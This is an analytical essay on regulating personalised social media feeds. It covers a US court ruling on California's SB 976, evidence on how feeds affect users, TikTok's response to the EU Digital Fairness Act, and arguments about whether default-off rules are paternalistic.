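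Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction to block key parts of the law. They argued that choosing what to show a teenager is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026, finding that they were unlikely to win. His decision did not settle the case.

The companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated content moderation as protected expression. Davila accepted that a platform makes a value judgement when it bans posts about self-harm, but described a personalised feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the judge's example of a platform that recommends cat videos because an algorithm has predicted that the user will watch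 them, not because its managers have an opinion about cats.

Much of the evidence about feeds conflicts with the idea that they simply mirror their users. Switching on X's algorithm moved some users' opinions to the right, so the feed did more than reflect them. Milli and colleagues found that people preferred the most recent political posts to the ones Twitter's algorithm chose, so the feed did not reflect their interests accurately either. Firms also decide how much weight to give a reply relative to a complaint, which is a judgement about what matters, even if it is mostly a commercial one.

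Still, the ruling could stand even if feeds don't simply reflect what users want. A slot machine changes how people behave without expressing anything, and a feed might influence teenagers in the same way. To show that their feeds are speech, the companies would need to identify a message they are expressing through them. That would be awkward for firms that otherwise argue that they give users what they want, especially Meta, which also faces many lawsuits over addiction.

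Under Davila's distinction, a platform that demotes insults because it thinks public debate should be civil has a better claim to protection than one that maximises viewing time, because it is making a value judgement. A state could therefore find it easier to restrict personalisation than to require a particular kind of healthier ranking.

If feeds shape interests, the law's default makes more sense than it does under the judge's account. It would protect teenagers before a feed had changed what they wanted, when switching it off does the most good. But the protection ends at 18, and parents deciding whether to consent can't see a feed's effects any better than their children can.

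### Weak evidence and the cost to contented users

TikTok objected to the science behind the new rules in its response to the Commission's consultation. *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act* summarises the response, in which the company argued that research on "digital addiction" is still developing and that screen time alone is a poor measure of harm. TikTok also asked lawmakers not to impose duties on very large platforms that overlap with those in the DSA.

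The point about screen time is fair, because people can spend hours on something they value. The experiments on feeds and political opinions have also found small effects or none. Changes that seem good can backfire. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, participants felt lonelier and more anxious. A regulator that ordered every platform to hide such posts might make people worse off without finding out.

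But this argument is stronger against fixed design rules than against a duty to investigate. Platforms hold most of the data that could settle the question, and they have little reason to look for harms that keep people using the product. Articles 34 and 35 require the firm to find out whether its feed is harmful, without presuming that it is. The Commission could apply the same standard to itself by asking for randomised tests of the changes it demands.

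People who like their feeds could lose something too. When Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, the users saw more posts from untrustworthy sources and spent much less time on the platforms. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the Digital Fairness Act would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 per person in the EU, including the value of lost time. The American students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that taking away something people value could easily do more harm than the proposal would prevent. If the change is a setting that users can reverse, they can get their old feed back with a few taps.

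### Is it paternalism?

Someone may accept all the evidence of harm and still object that adults should decide for themselves what to watch. A rule is paternalistic if it overrides people's choices for their own good. The rules differ in how far they do this, and the difference is clearest in what happens to a user who does nothing.

| Rule | What a user who does nothing gets |
|---|---|
| DSA Article 27 | The usual feed, with an explanation in the terms and conditions |
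| DSA Article 38 | The usual feed, with an alternative available |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Autoplay and endless scrolling, with a way to turn them off |
| Option the Commission rejected | No autoplay or endless scrolling until the user turns them on |
| SB 976, for minors | A feed without personalisation, unless a parent consents |
| DSA Articles 34 and 35 | A feed that the platform has had to make less risky |

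Changing a default overrides nobody's decision. Every feed has a default, and firms currently choose it to suit themselves. A different default also has some public support. In the Commission's consultation, 72% of respondents wanted new binding rules, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that 58% of those who favoured EU action on addictive design wanted such features off until people opted in. People who answer consultations are unlikely to be typical, so these figures are weak evidence of what the public as a whole wants.

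Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) reply to the charge of paternalism by questioning how free users' current choices are. They argue that business models that depend on engagement predictably lead to manipulative and addictive designs, and that firms' advantages in power and information make these designs possible. On this view, the rules protect people's autonomy. The reply is convincing where people exceed limits they have set for themselves, as many participants did in Allcott and colleagues' study of phone use. It is less convincing when applied to someone who knows how a feed works, has thought about it and likes it.

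The duty to reduce risk is harder to defend against the objection, because users can't opt out of it. When someone with depression watches many videos about sadness, the videos may be making the illness worse, or they may be a comfort from people who understand it. If TikTok has to vary the feed, it will help some of these viewers and frustrate others. Vendrov and Nixon's warning about a recommender that suppresses justified anger also applies to governments. A regulator with the power to make platforms show fewer distressing videos could be tempted to count videos that embarrass the government as distressing. The Commission's demand that TikTok follow people's explicit wishes carries less of this risk than a list of unhealthy subjects would.

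Another reply is that people may want a rule because they can't get what they want by acting alone. In June 2026 the Hamilton Project at Brookings, an American think tank, published *Product market traps in social media*, a paper by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues that draws policy lessons from the experiment with students. Many of the students would have paid for everyone on campus to leave TikTok, though they wouldn't leave by themselves, so a rule that got everyone off it would give them something they wanted.

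The brief discusses several options: voluntary schemes for groups to leave together, taxes or fees on social media, broad limits on children's use, and changes to competition enforcement. Voluntary schemes best preserve individual choice but may be unstable, since the students still wanted money to leave even when many others were leaving too. A tax would be more stable, but it would also fall on people who benefit from the product and wouldn't change how the feed ranks posts.

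Bursztyn and colleagues think their evidence best supports restricting features that make life worse for people who stay off a platform. Platforms can create such features by widening the divide between people with accounts and people without them. A rule that opened more of a platform to non-members would take little from members who enjoy it and would make it easier for the rest to leave.

None of this gives a majority the right to close a platform that others enjoy. Only a third of the TikTok users in the experiment said they would prefer a world without TikTok. The argument also depends on people knowing they would be better off without the product. Many of the students knew this, but a football fan who has come to love betting videos might vote to keep them.
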